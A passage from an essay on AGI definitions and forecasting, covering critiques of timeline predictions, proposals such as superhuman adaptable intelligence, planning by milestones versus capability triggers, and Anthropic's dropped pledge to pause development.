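Some objections relied on what AI couldn't yet do. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts that AGI won't be close by that date. Its first reason is that leading models did badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, so the puzzle scores are no longer a reason to expect a long wait. The prediction could still come true for other reasons, such as AI's difficulty with learning on the job.

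Kapoor and Narayanan also used examples that are now out of date. In 2025 they wrote that OpenAI's o3 model could handle only tasks where errors had minor consequences, and that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. A year later they saw growing evidence that agents could work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. Their argument about adoption doesn't depend on those examples.

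They had also warned readers of AI as Normal Technology not to change their minds because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. The same caution should apply to one impressive model, but the evidence from 2026 includes several companies' models and many kinds of tests, which makes it harder to dismiss than a single release.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Other critics still want a single guiding aim, but a better one than AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose aiming for AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long doubted that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

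Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general" because they don't think people are general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but a computer program beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made us good at tasks that helped us survive, and we rarely notice the tasks we can't do. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited memory, time and attention. They have a point, but it mostly concerns the word "general", since none of the AI companies' definitions requires people to be able to learn everything.

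Measuring how fast a system learns would catch a weakness that many tests miss, such as the imaginary AI accountant's inability to learn on the job. However, the new definition has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in others. They reject OpenAI's definition partly because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but showing that a system could learn "any task humans can do" would require a similarly endless list. The new definition also doesn't specify how fast a system must learn, so we couldn't say whether one that learned bookkeeping in a day and nursing in five years would qualify. Nor does it define "utility", so it's unclear which tasks beyond human ability count. Predicting when a system will meet this definition would be no easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

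Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method succeeds by suiting the problems it faces. AlphaFold, for instance, transformed the prediction of protein shapes because DeepMind designed it for that purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialised systems could.

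The theorem is less damaging to AGI than this suggests, because most of the problems it covers have no pattern to learn, whereas real tasks have a lot in common. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can work through spreadsheets and learn unfamiliar games, for example. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that Astra specialises internally, since they allow for models that send different tasks to different parts of the model. But if that counts as specialisation, their advice gives developers little reason to stop building general systems.

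They also make a more testable technical claim, that errors in today's language models build up exponentially with length, which makes long tasks brittle. The reasoning is that if each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance of getting *n* steps right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from one very long prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose the agents wrote only 1% of those tokens, or 26 million. For even odds of writing them all without a fatal error, they would need an error rate below about one in 37 million per token. The agents much more likely made many mistakes and corrected them, which the formula doesn't allow for.

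Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed Google's claim with three colleagues and pointed out that the company hadn't released the prompt, the code or the records of the run. Toy operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents may have copied or remembered existing ones. Even so, work on this scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors inevitably overwhelm long tasks.

### AGI as a way to end an argument

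The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that build it, focuses more on how people use the idea of AGI than on what AGI is. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its clearest example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. On this reasoning, a future benefit that nobody has to describe in detail justifies almost any present harm.

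The institute also argues that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing to companies that already control the data and computing power. It says that AGI's apparent inevitability gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes, and that nurses, parents and other people with direct experience lose influence to technical experts.

The objection to Schmidt's argument doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives. Even if it came in 2028, people would still have to build power lines and persuade governments to cooperate. But the institute also argued that AGI was far off, citing the survey of the AAAI community and dismissing the leading mathematics tests as closed-ended questions. The survey included no dates, and AI systems have since contributed to proofs of open problems. Critics who rely on AGI being far off may lose the argument about present harms when AI improves,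 even though those harms are just as real.

The claim that governments do nothing is only partly right, since fear of powerful AI has evidently prompted some action. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluations of advanced models, and that two members of Congress had drafted a bill that would require independent audits. But the bill would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and critics warned that this might block some laws to protect children without replacing them. If so, concern about future AI would displace protection against present harm, much as the AI Now Institute feared.

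The institute also objects that companies always describe AGI as just over the horizon. That is partly an argument for naming dates, because nobody can check a prediction that AGI will do something "soon". If Schmidt had said that AGI would be cutting emissions by 2030, we could check in 2030.

### Ranges, milestones and triggers

Suppose a hospital network has to decide when to install backup systems to keep it running during an AI-run cyberattack. It could plan around a single year, a range of years, several dated milestones, or the point when AI reaches a specified capability.

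| Approach | What the hospitals would hear | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | "Be ready by 2028" | The year may be wrong, and people may read it as a forecast of AGI |
| Range | "It could come between 2027 and 2044" | It doesn't say when to start |
| Dated milestones | "Audit by June 2027, install by December, rehearse by March 2028" | The dates don't move if AI improves faster than expected |
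| Capability trigger | "Start when AI can break into a protected network on its own" | Starting then may be too late, and somebody has to run the test |

Of these, a range most accurately reflects what forecasters know, and Toby Ord's argument for broad distributions applies to it. But people may find it hard to act together on a wide range, as Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggested.

Dated milestones divide a large task into parts that someone can check. They don't mention AGI, and they come closest to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mean by specific goals. A hospital that misses its June audit, for example, learns that it is behind while it can still catch up.

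Capability triggers are appealing because planners don't have to guess the year, but they still have to guess how fast AI is improving. Suppose an AI that can complete a 160-hour project, about a month of full-time work, would be dangerous without a certain safeguard, and that the safeguard takes 18 months to build. If the length of project that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times while the safeguard is being built, so planners have to start when AI can complete projects of about 7 hours. If the length doubles every seven months, they can wait until it reaches about 27 hours. Planners who assume seven months when the true figure is four will finish the safeguard almost eight months late.

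Still, one advantage of a trigger over a date is that nobody spends the money if progress stalls before AI reaches the 7-hour mark. Planners could combine the two by requiring the hospitals to install their backups by December 2027 or within six months of an AI passing the test, whichever comes first. OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 agreement used this kind of rule for Microsoft's rights to confidential research.

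### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted one of the best-known sets of capability triggers in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards each required, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

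Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May.

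Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

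People who relied on the pledge are no better off if Karnofsky is right that the rules allowed the change. A company gives up little by promising to pause until its models come near the threshold, so nobody knows before then how firmly it will keep the promise. The company also usually judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and the promise gives it a reason to decide that the model hasn't. Pressure from rivals gave the company more to lose by pausing, as we would expect from the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

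The revision is better evidence about voluntary promises than about triggers. Anthropic could just as easily have dropped a promise to pause on 1 March 2026. In June, according to Transformer, it argued that the world should be able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. That position is consistent with its reasons for the revision, because a pause that also bound its rivals would not put it at a disadvantage.

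Governments can stop a release whether or not the company agrees. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, because of concerns about hacking that had already led to a block on Anthropic's Fable model. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that officials had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. OpenAI couldn't have known in advance which ability would prompt the White House to act. Anthropic's 2023 policy did publish levels, but nobody outside the company could enforce them. A reliable trigger would need both a published threshold and someone with the authority to act on it.

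### Does the date change what anyone should do?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think attention to timelines is mostly wasted. They argue that a good plan works whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2035, and that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile. Their main example of a good plan is to stop developing more powerful models until it is safe to continue.

They also think short timelines lead people to abandon good projects. Suppose a project to train safety inspectors would do 10 units of good in 2027, 20 in 2028 and 40 in 2029. Its founder hears that AGI may arrive at the end of 2028 and drops the project because it would peak too late. After several months of searching, she starts a quicker one that does 5 units of good in 2027 and 15 in 2028. If AGI does arrive at the end of 2028, the quicker project will have done 20 units of good, but the original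 would have done 30. She ignored the good that the original project would have done before its peak.

This reasoning is convincing for actions that are useful under almost any forecast, such as repairing insecure software, but less so for projects that do no good until they are finished. Someone choosing between a six-year doctorate and a government job starting next month has good reason to care whether AGI is three years away or twenty. Forecasts also matter to people who haven't yet decided that AI deserves their attention. A minister with many other urgent problems may not assign any staff to AGI without evidence that it could arrive during her time in office.

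Even a campaign for an immediate pause depends on a rough forecast. Its supporters want to stop AI development now because they think catastrophe is too likely and too close. If they were confident that dangerous AI was fifty years away, they could let development continue for decades and still stop it in time. They need to believe the danger could come soon, though they don't need to choose between 2028 and 2032.
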